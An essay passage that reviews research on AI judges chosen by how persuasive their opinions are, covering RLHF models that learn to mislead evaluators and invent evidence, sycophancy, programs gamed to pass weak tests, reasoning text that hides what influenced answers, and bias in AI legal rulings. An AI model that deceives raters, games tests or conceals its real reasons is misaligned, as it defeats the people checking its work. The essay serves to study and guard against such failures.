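Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether this happens with people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, a general one based on the preferences of users of a public chatbot site and a specialised one based on people's assessments of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

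People then assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who could code had ten minutes per program. The researchers paid both groups more for correct assessments.

| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
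| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness barely improved on any of them and fell by 1.8 points in the first. The last two columns show how often wrong outputs persuade evaluators, and such outputs could let a less accurate AI win Volokh's contest.

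The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the trained model's work as the original's. They used the full three minutes on each question and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it could switch partway from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its invented statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

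Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check whether it was true. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Many of the programming problems were also cut short.

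Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the questions with the general reward model, using a newer model and making the whole passage available. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. The original paper's lead author told them that the limits on information were deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. They reply that the paper never mentions this, and that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They still accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead those people.

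This criticism makes the sizes in the table unreliable, at least for the questions. It also gives Volokh some support, because a reward model built from people's preferences made answers more accurate once the evidence was available. To get the same result with an AI judge, a developer would have to give the whole case file to the AI, the reward model and the people who provide the ratings. Using ratings from retired judges who read only the opinion would recreate the conditions in which the original experiment went wrong.

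### When selecting for persuasion reduced accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested something much closer to the second search in Volokh's design. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults talked to language models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. Then, at each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

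Choosing from twelve drafts this way made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive with open models that the researchers had given only basic conversational training. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. That loss was small, and twelve drafts are few compared with a hundred. Accuracy fell more between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so this comparison can't show that training for approval was responsible.

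Commercial models gained much less from picking the best reply, an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This fits the drafting example, since a search has less to exploit when the drafts vary less. A developer could therefore make an AI judge safer by making its drafts more alike, but the judge would also lose some good arguments.

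The AI was more persuasive when it gave people more information, with each additional factual claim adding about 0.3 points. False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16.0%. That is between six and seven false claims instead of about one.

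This is fairly good news for a court, because removing false claims from an opinion might barely make it less persuasive. A developer would then lose little by checking citations and quotations before the reward model scores a draft. But the study can't show whether persuasion led people to wrong conclusions, because political issues have no answer key. Its participants were also members of the public with no case file, and an opinion that cites 60 authorities might impress them but annoy a retired judge.

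### Agreeing with whoever is rating

Raters may also reward a model for telling them what they already think. The resulting sycophancy is one of the better-documented side effects of preference training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews several studies of it. In one, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In another, they supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they heard. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users so much that it had become unreliable.

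Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a model's first answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Optimising for approval by picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the remaining majority, where corrections scored higher.

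The same paper finds that the effect almost disappears when a model is already confident in its answer, because it then writes hardly any wrong replies for training to reward. Volokh's design removes this protection when the program decides a case, because the program must write the best opinion it can for every result, including results it would never otherwise have considered.

An AI deciding between a tenant and a landlord can't please both, but one that drafts for a human judge is more prone to sycophancy because the judge may reveal which way he is leaning. In the contest, the AI would not know who was reading, but training could still teach it what most evaluators believe. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, including mistaken ones, though they offer this only as a possible explanation. An AI trained on such ratings would repeat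 the evaluators' misunderstandings of the law. Volokh's definition of persuasion would not reveal the problem, because it counts an evaluator as persuaded even if she agreed from the start.

However, a few emphatic rejections can outweigh many slight preferences, because the reward model in effect averages the logarithm of the odds instead of counting wins. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of evaluators prefer the opinion with the wrong result, but in the tenth, 98% prefer the correct one. The nine add 0.2 each to the wrong side, 1.8 in total, while the tenth adds 3.9 to the correct side, so the correct result scores higher on average. Evaluators who reliably recognise the worst errors would therefore help training more than their overall record suggests, although a program that searches through a hundred drafts could still find the kinds of wrong opinion that they slightly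 prefer.

### Remedies in training

Developers could subtract points whenever a model agrees with a mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024. The method needs software that reliably recognises agreement. In law, it also needs someone to say which beliefs are mistaken, so it couldn't be used in hard cases.

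Planting errors in opinions is a good way to test what evaluators catch, but it may make an AI trained on approval look better than it is. Wen and colleagues tried a software detector that analyses a model's internal activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. Human readers could have the same difficulty, because people plant the errors they can think of, while training for approval preserves the ones that raters missed. This is another reason to test evaluators on the AI's own mistakes as well.

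Opposing critics have a mixed record. In the Google DeepMind study of mathematics problems, which used an AI evaluator, a critic helped only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques. No comparable result seems to exist for human evaluators reading opinions by a judge trained to win their approval.

The most successful remedy has been to reward correct answers directly. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Developers of an AI judge could reward correct answers in easy cases and checkable steps in hard ones, such as accurate quotations or a correct count of days. But a checkable reward can still fail if it checks too little. In the same study's programming task, the model earned its reward when a program passed two tests, and it learned to write programs that passed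 simple tests and failed harder ones. An AI judge rewarded only for genuine citations could similarly learn to cite real cases in a bad argument.

Training an AI judge to imitate well-regarded opinions may be safer than training it to win evaluators' approval. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to copy the most persuasive earlier conversations, without using a reward model, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasiveness did not measurably change. An AI judge trained by imitation would probably be less persuasive than the one Volokh has in mind, but its persuasiveness might be better evidence of quality.

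### Training on the test and being selected by it

Goodhart's law is much weaker when nobody trains on the measure and testers use it only to accept or reject finished systems. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with an example about AI systems in general that also applies to judges. Suppose developers have 100 ideas for building an AI judge, and only ten would produce a sound one. The contest passes nine of the ten sound judges and nine of the 90 unsound ones. If the developers build all 100 without using the contest and then enter them, 18 pass, and half of those are sound.

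Suppose the developers train every judge until it passes. If a small change in style is enough to turn a failure into a pass, all 100 pass and only 10% are sound. The 50% in the first version follows from the arithmetic, but this 10% is a guess about what training would do, because training might also make some judges sounder.

Selection also has limits. If only one idea in 100 were sound, and a sound judge were only twice as likely to pass as an unsound one, a judge that passed would have about a 2% chance of being sound. A company that lost one contest would also study the results before entering the next. Over several of Volokh's reruns, one every three years, this would start to resemble training on the test, even if no test cases leaked. The post accepts that developers can overfit to a measure in this way but says that in practice it causes far less trouble than direct training.

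Keeping every useful measure out of training would also be wasteful. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training already includes many measures that partly track what developers want, and that some are more useful in training and others are better held back. For an AI judge, it seems sensible to train on the accuracy of citations and on answers to easy cases, where optimising does the least harm, and to save the panel's approval for the final test.

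Using different people for the test would not be enough. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators had no part in training, and the general reward model had learned from anonymous users of a website, yet the trained model still misled the evaluators. If retired judges tend to trust a confident summary of the record, an AI trained on the ratings of ten of them will persuade ten others in the same way. So the developers would have to leave persuasion ratings out of training. They would have a strong commercial reason not to, since the winner of the contest could sell its program to the courts.

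An AI that chose results by Volokh's formula, picking the most persuasive draft opinion, would optimise for approval in every case, even if it had never been trained on approval. His standard requires only that the opinions persuade, so a program could instead decide the case first and then write a single opinion explaining the decision. Developers could run the same model both ways on several hundred easy cases. If it got more of them wrong when it picked the most persuasive draft, the court would have good reason to refuse that design, even if its opinions won the contest.

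## Whether an AI judge's written reasons show what decided the case

Even if a program decides a case before it writes the opinion, the opinion may leave out what decided the case. Volokh accepts this because he asks an AI judge only for persuasive reasons, not for "a true account of why the result was reached".

### Justifications, causes and reasoning text

In the text message case, an opinion for the landlord might include the reasons that a text is a form of writing and that the tenant received it. These reasons are a justification, meaning they show why the result is legally acceptable. A causal explanation would identify what caused the program to produce that result. The justification could be equally sound whether the landlord won because of the statute's wording, because his argument came first in the file, or because of the tenant's surname.

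Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Like a judge's private notes, this text might compare two readings of the statute and settle on one. It can affect the ruling because the model generates its answer partly from it. But the model produces this reasoning one fragment at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process makes it include every influence on the result. Both the reasoning and the opinion can therefore lack faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its output.

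If Volokh's program rules for the tenant, the immediate cause is that the draft for her scored 58% and the draft for the landlord scored 47%. These scores would not appear in any opinion. The opinion could still partly show what decided the case if its argument about what the legislators of 1974 wanted produced the higher score, but not if a confident tone did.

*A Theory of Judicial Candor* distinguishes two standards for human judges. The narrow standard forbids a judge to say things she believes to be false or misleading. The broader one also requires her to be forthright about weaknesses in her legal reasoning and about influences that may have motivated it. If Volokh is right that an AI has no real views, it can't violate the narrow standard, so a court could test it only against the broader one.

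### Changing one detail at a time

Testers check faithfulness by changing something in the case file and comparing the rulings and reasons before and after the change. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in court work, includes pairs of judicial decisions that differ only in details such as a party's gender or nationality. The model must classify a statement about the decision, such as a summary, as true or false. Its answer should be the same for both versions.

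Suppose testers have 500 tenancy files in which the law allows either result. They make two copies of each, identical except that the tenant is called Emily Clarke in one and Fatima Hussain in the other. The AI judge rules the same way on both copies of 440 files. In 40 files the tenant wins only as Clarke, and in 20 only as Hussain. Testers should expect some differences, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, but random differences would go in each direction about equally often. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The tenant therefore probably does worse as Hussain, by about 20 files in 500, or four percentage points.

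The testers then read the opinions in the 60 files where the ruling changed. If almost none gives the name as a reason, some of those opinions are unfaithful, but the testers can't tell which. Chance might have changed the ruling in 20 files in each direction, leaving only 20 that changed because of the name. The test can show that the program is biased, but not that bias decided any particular tenant's case.

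The same method works with the order of the parties' arguments. Changing that order altered many rulings in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. Testers can also change a fact that the opinion relies on. If the AI says the tenant wins because 49 days passed, they can change the dates so that only 25 passed. If the tenant still wins, the number of days probably didn't decide the case, unless the file contains another good reason to rule for her.

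### Models that use hints without saying so

Most experiments on faithfulness use multiple-choice questions, not legal cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to such questions and looked for cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning text in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it acknowledged this in its reasoning text less than 2% of the time. An AI judge trained on approval might similarly learn to exploit evaluators' preferences without mentioning them.

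Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. He asked each one 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, a little like a note in a court file saying that a senior judge favours the landlord. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate was only 53.9%.

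These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and he notes that the model may have changed since the earlier study. A second way of classifying the same answers also raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI judge would hide an influence, although both studies found that models often hide them.

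In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time while reasoning and never in its answer. This result is more important for courts because an opinion corresponds to the final answer, so a court that publishes only the opinion might withhold the model's most informative text. Publishing the reasoning text as well would help, but that text might become less informative if developers then trained the model on evaluators' approval of it.

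*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that searching it for particular words can mislead. For example, a note about the senior judge's opinion might prompt an AI to look again at the word "delivered" and find a good argument there. If that argument persuaded it, an opinion containing only the argument would leave out the note but give the reason for the decision.

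### When explanations help predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make decisions about health, business and ethics, and explain them. Other AI models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

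(A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 0.25. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 0.11 to 0.365. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

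This is the best evidence that an AI judge's opinions could help lawyers predict its later rulings. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next decision wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. A lawyer who had treated the first explanation as a rule would have advised her client wrongly.

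Such failures may reflect difficulty explaining a decision rather than an attempt to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts. This would still be a problem for a court, which most needs accurate explanations of how those facts were used.

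Developers have been cautious about relying on reasoning text. In its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". That may have changed, since Anthropic has released several newer models. Still, a leading developer released a widely used model without a good way to measure whether its reasoning was faithful.

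### Tests on legal decisions

In October 2026, Sadhu, Arora and Seth published *Cited but Not Consulted*, which tests whether the legal authority a model names affects its decision. They gave seven fairly small models the facts of real cases and asked about one legal provision, then about another on the same facts. The models had to name the authority they relied on, and across all the tests they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. In one set of 30 human rights cases, however, the verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases when the question moved from the right to private life to the ban on torture.

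An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the state may have violated both rights or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the right answers differed. A similar test on confidentiality agreements had 12 such cases, and the models changed their answers in 50% to 67% of them. A model that answered both versions correctly would have changed its answer in all 12. But these models were right on only 58% to 77% of the full set of agreements. If they were that accurate on each version, and their mistakes on the two versions were independent, their answers would change in about 51% to 64% of cases. So the result could mean that the models considered the clause but often misunderstood it.

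The researchers also replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in excerpts from American opinions. This changed the models' choice of legal rule in at most 21.7% of cases. That is hardly a fault, since the rest of the excerpt stayed the same and a careful judge shouldn't change her mind because of a name. The study supports the modest conclusion that an opinion's citation of the right statute is weak evidence that the statute decided the case, but it doesn't establish that models ignore the law they cite.

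Evidence that irrelevant facts affect AI rulings is stronger. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered details that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's wealth or whether the court broadcast the trial. Of the 15 models, 14 showed significant bias overall when set to give their least random answers. Where sex made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences, and defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones. Research on human judges has found similar patterns. Models that came closer to the real sentences were more biased, so training an AI to match human judges may teach it their prejudices.

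Hu and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning, and they didn't examine the models' stated reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did examine them in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, but in decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They changed one sentence about the applicant's religion in otherwise identical loan applications. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debts. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

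Either of those loan decisions could persuade an expert who read it alone. The problem appears only when the two are compared, and Volokh's contest gives evaluators just one version of each case. Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for that comparison. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning steps was not highly correlated with bias in the answers, with most correlations below 0.6. Checking the reasoning would therefore give some warning but could easily miss a biased decision.

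### What unfaithful reasons would cost

Suppose an AI judge rules for the landlord in the text message case because of the tenant's surname, but its opinion gives as the reason that a text is a form of writing. The tenant's lawyer spends the appeal arguing about the meaning of "writing". If she wins that point and the appeal court sends the case back, the program can rule for the landlord again on a different ground. It can write a good opinion for either side, so correcting its stated reasons may never expose the real one. If she loses, the appeal court has approved a legal argument without considering the bias.

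The opinion can also mislead later litigants, like the landlord who made sure his tenants read their messages but lost because of his poor records. Other courts face less risk in adopting its rule about text messages, because a sensible rule does them little harm wherever it came from.

According to *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025), writing reasons is expected to discipline judges, and courts would also lose some of that discipline. Drafting an opinion for each side before deciding restrains an AI only if weak legal arguments receive low scores.

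### Whether a sound justification is enough

Defenders of Volokh can point out that human judges' written reasons don't reliably show what decided the case either. Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) reports the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, but the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendants' characteristics. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which a 10°F rise in temperature, which judges don't usually give as a reason, reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%.

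Defenders can add that a court doesn't need to give the actual reasons for its decision if anyone can check the justification it offers. This argument is convincing in easy cases. If 49 days passed and the statute allows 30, the tenant should get her deposit back whatever happened inside the program. If an ordinary program counted the days, the written reasons for this part of the decision would even be faithful, since the court could inspect every step of the calculation.

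In a hard case, either result can be soundly justified, so a sound justification can't assure the losing party that the choice didn't depend on something irrelevant. The same is true of discretionary decisions such as criminal sentences. If the law allows anything from two to five years, an AI could give every man four years and every woman three, and justify each sentence well. A justification therefore reveals least about what caused the decision in the kind of case that led Volokh to prefer persuasion to correctness.

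His better reply is that testing can expose bias without the written reasons. Spamann and Klöhn could show that the judges as a group were biased, but each judge saw only one version of the case, so the researchers couldn't compare one judge's rulings on both versions. Testers can give an AI both versions of thousands of cases. This is much better than reading opinions for finding a suspected bias, and it can also catch biases that no one had suspected. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read sample applications and propose factors to test, and they found that some models favoured candidates who spoke Spanish or wrote more formally.

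Testing still has limits that honest reasons would not have. Testers can find only the influences that a person or program chooses to vary. Detecting small effects also takes many cases. With 100 loan applications, a difference of 3.7 percentage points would amount to about four decisions, which could easily be chance. Testers also need to know which facts are irrelevant. Hu and colleagues had to leave out bribery cases when they varied defendants' occupations, because the law may treat a bribed official differently. In the text message case, a test could show that the tenant's age affected the ruling, but not whether it should have. Lawyers might disagree about that, since an older tenant may be less likely to read texts.

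Volokh's proposal for dealing with a failed test is also risky. If changing a witness's race changes the result, he would ask the program to explain the difference and adjust the program only if the explanation doesn't persuade the evaluators. But the loan example shows that a model can give plausible financial reasons for opposite decisions on the same finances. The evaluators should presume bias when two files with different results differ only in something the law forbids the court to consider, however good the explanation sounds.

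A court could offer individual litigants something similar. If Ms Hussain suspected that she had lost because of her name, the court could run her file 100 times under her own name and 100 times under another, such as Clarke. If she won 30 times as Hussain and 70 times as Clarke, she would have much stronger grounds for appeal than any written opinion could give her. The court would have to control the testing, because litigants with unlimited access could search for wording that wins. It would also have to decide what to do if she won 50 times under each name, which would show no bias about her name but would suggest that chance had decided her case.

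## Who should evaluate the opinions and how to keep them independent

The persuasion test's score consists entirely of people's opinions, whereas a court can rerun Ms Hussain's file without asking what anyone thinks of the rulings. Whoever picks the evaluators therefore has some control over which AI wins. Volokh usually imagines ten retired judges, but he is open to very different panels, particularly for courts that develop the law.

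### What different evaluators would reward

Retired judges would probably favour opinions like the ones they used to write. Volokh says in a footnote that they may still respond to emotional appeals that the existing legal culture accepts, and he considers those appeals legitimate persuasion. An AI that won their approval would tend to preserve that culture, including habits that people outside the courts want to change.

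Practising lawyers would value an opinion they could use to advise their next client. But a lawyer who acts mainly for landlords may favour an AI that interprets notice requirements leniently, so organisers would need to seat equal numbers from each side. Academics have fewer clients and more time to trace an argument through the precedents. They may also reward originality, which is more useful in a journal article than in a ruling about a deposit.

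Litigants know best whether a judge understood their argument, but wanting to win may bias their view of the opinion. If every winner accepted the ruling and every loser rejected it, a perfect judge and one who tossed a coin would each persuade half the litigants. Organisers would learn more by asking the losing parties whether the opinion answered their arguments.

A single average for a mixed panel would hide these differences. If an AI persuades 80% of retired judges but only 50% of tenants' lawyers, a housing court should see both figures before it adopts the AI.

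### How a legal philosophy enters the score

Experts with the same training can disagree about method. Volokh mentions disputes over whether judges should follow a statute's text or its purpose, and whether legal rules should be predictable or flexible. Evaluators also disagree about which moral principles should settle a close case.

In the text message case, suppose an AI rules for the landlord based on the statute's literal words. Its opinion persuades 80% of textualists and 30% of purposivists, who look to the statute's purpose. Half of the human judges write similar opinions. The other half rule for the tenant based on the statute's purpose, and their opinions persuade 30% of textualists and 80% of purposivists. On a panel of seven textualists and three purposivists, the AI passes because it scores 65% and the human judges average 55%. If the panel has three textualists and seven purposivists,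 the human average is still 55%, but the AI fails because the same opinion scores only 45%.

Most cases don't divide lawyers this way. Volokh notes that about half of the US Supreme Court's recent decisions were unanimous and more than two-thirds had at most two dissenters, even though that court takes unusually hard cases. If only one test case in ten split the evaluators like this, the 20-point swing would shrink to two points overall. That could still decide a close contest, so organisers should publish each evaluator's general approach and report each camp's scores separately.

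### Political panels and long terms

Volokh accepts that choosing an AI may remain a political process for courts that develop the law. Elected leaders could serve as the evaluators, or voters could elect experts to the panel, much as they sometimes elect delegates to constitutional conventions. Those candidates would campaign on their judicial philosophies. In states that elect their highest judges, advocacy groups could question the competing programs and publish endorsements.

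He expects developers to offer programs with rival judicial approaches, and the winner would depend on who evaluated them. Presidents and senators already choose human justices partly for their ideology, so he sees no reason to object when they choose an AI the same way. That is a reasonable defence of the panel's legitimacy, but persuading like-minded officials may show only that the program shares their views. Persuading evaluators who disagree with one another is better evidence that its reasoning is sound.

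Officials could also learn much more about an AI than they can about a human nominee. Nominees usually avoid saying how they would decide future cases, and the standard excuse is that a judge might later feel bound by the answer. Volokh points out that a program wouldn't worry about losing face, so officials could give it as many test cases as they liked. But a governor who expected a lawsuit over his own election could check how each program would decide it. Volokh recognises the human version of this danger, in which a president picks a justice for the sake of a case that affects the president's business. He mentions that it would help if designers programmed the AI to refuse questions about future decisions, or to say only how it would have decided past cases.

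A new contest every three years could make a court's philosophy swing with each election. Volokh would prevent that by keeping the panel of evaluators stable while the programs change. He suggests staggered eighteen-year terms, borrowing the length from proposals for Supreme Court term limits, though he says any length would do. On a nine-member panel, one seat would open every two years, so each contest would involve only one or two new evaluators. A public panic about terrorism or street crime might influence those appointments, but most of the panel would have been appointed earlier.

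Long terms have a drawback that Volokh doesn't discuss. An evaluator appointed in 2030 would still be choosing judges in 2047, and by then developers would have had years to study her tastes. Drawing the evaluators for each contest at random from a larger pool would reduce this problem.

### How many ratings a contest needs

Volokh's example of ten cases and ten evaluators gives the AI 100 ratings. Suppose the human judges persuade evaluators 80% of the time in the long run and the AI 75%. Even if every rating were independent, the AI would match or beat the human average by luck in about 13% of contests.

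Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of ratings needed on each side to detect a difference between two persuasion rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one. For rates of 80% and 75%, n is about 1,090. Detecting a gap half that size requires an n nearly four times as large.

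These figures assume independent ratings, but evaluators who read the same opinion will tend to react alike. Let ρ measure how similar the ratings of one opinion are, from 0 (no more alike than ratings of different opinions) to 1 (identical). If m evaluators read each opinion, organisers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten evaluators per opinion, this gives:

| Similarity of ratings (ρ) | Independent ratings that ten are worth | Ratings needed per side | Opinions needed per side |
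|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,090 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 2,070 | 207 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 4,030 | 403 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6,000 | 600 |

The two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study had a kappa of 0.116, and evaluators who agreed that little would be near the second row. When evaluators agree more, each one is more trustworthy, but the tenth adds less information because she mostly repeats what the other nine have said.

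Organisers could therefore save reading time by giving each opinion to fewer people. If ρ is 0.3 and three people evaluate each opinion, the contest would need only about 1,740 ratings per side, but about 580 opinions per side instead of 403. Human judges would have to write the extra opinions, which takes far longer than reading them. Having the AI and the human judges decide the same cases helps, because a difficult case then lowers both scores. How much this saves depends on the cases, and a small pilot could measure it.

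### Language models as evaluators

LLM graders are tempting for contests of this size because they can read thousands of opinions quickly and cheaply. The LLM grader in the Polish exam passed three judgments that the human examiners had failed, but the results of other studies are more mixed.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, who covered 22 cases, and three LLM graders compared its analyses with the court's reasoning and marked them out of five. On comprehensiveness, agreement among the LLM graders was 0.41 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.09 among the students. But each LLM grader's marks correlated weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues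 conclude that the LLM graders are consistent but can't replace people.

The students were more consistent than their agreement score of 0.09 suggests. Their marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but almost all the marks were high, and the score gives little credit for agreement when raters use only part of the scale. The low score also makes the students' average a poor standard for judging the LLM graders, because with three raters agreeing at only 0.09, even a perfect grader's marks would correlate with that average at roughly 0.5. The students and the LLM graders ranked the three sets of instructions given to GPT-5.4 in the same order, so LLM graders may be better at comparing systems over many cases than at marking a single opinion. On conciseness, however, the LLM graders agreed with one another no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

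OpenAI made both the model under test and one of the graders, which could have led to favouritism. There is little sign of it, because GPT-5.5's average mark was almost exactly the same as the students'.

The students' marks were also nearly unrelated to whether GPT-5.4 had correctly predicted the court's decision. Its analyses averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Organisers who want to know whether evaluators accept a result have to ask them directly.

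Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement in *AppellateGen*. They had language models draft appeal judgments in Chinese cases, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade the drafts, and asked four legal experts to review 50 of the cases. The correlation between the grader and the experts ranged from 0.45 for the handling of facts to 0.77 for the verdict. But the grader had an answer key that included the real court's decision, and it had to give zero for the verdict if a draft reached the opposite result, which makes agreement on the verdict much easier. No such key would exist for a new hard case. The same model had also produced the first version of the benchmark's annotations, so one misreading could affect both the answer key and the grades.

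Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, go further and call their LLM grader more reliable than human raters. They asked legal experts and OpenAI's o3-mini to rate section headings for US Supreme Court briefs. The experts often disagreed, and some gave explanations so generic that the researchers suspected them of using AI. The team then shuffled the ratings and reworded the explanations, and one of the paper's authors scored the ratings out of five. The LLM grader averaged 4.6 on one task and 4.9 on the other, while the human raters' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2 on the first and from 3.1 to 4.3 on the second.

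That comparison depends on one person's opinion, and it may show only that the human raters were careless. The grader, o3-mini, also had a possible conflict of interest. When models summarised a section of a brief in a heading, o3-mini gave its highest average mark, 4.3, to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The lawyers' own headings averaged 4.0, even after the researchers had used o3-mini's marks to remove the weaker ones. Volokh makes a related point about appeals, asking why anyone would have an AI program's decision reviewed by much the same program. At the least, a developer's model should not grade the same developer's AI judge.

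The suspicion about the human raters should concern the organisers of any panel, who could pay retired judges for their assessments and receive a chatbot's instead. To guard against this, organisers could have evaluators read under supervision or ask them to explain a sample of their assessments in conversation.

LLM graders also change their verdicts easily under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 grading tasks, none of them legal. Repeating the request or making a trivial change to it altered only 2–9% of verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25–71%, and up to ten rounds of argument from another language model altered 62–91%. On tasks with known answers, most of the changes were for the worse. The most effective opening was to claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the grader.

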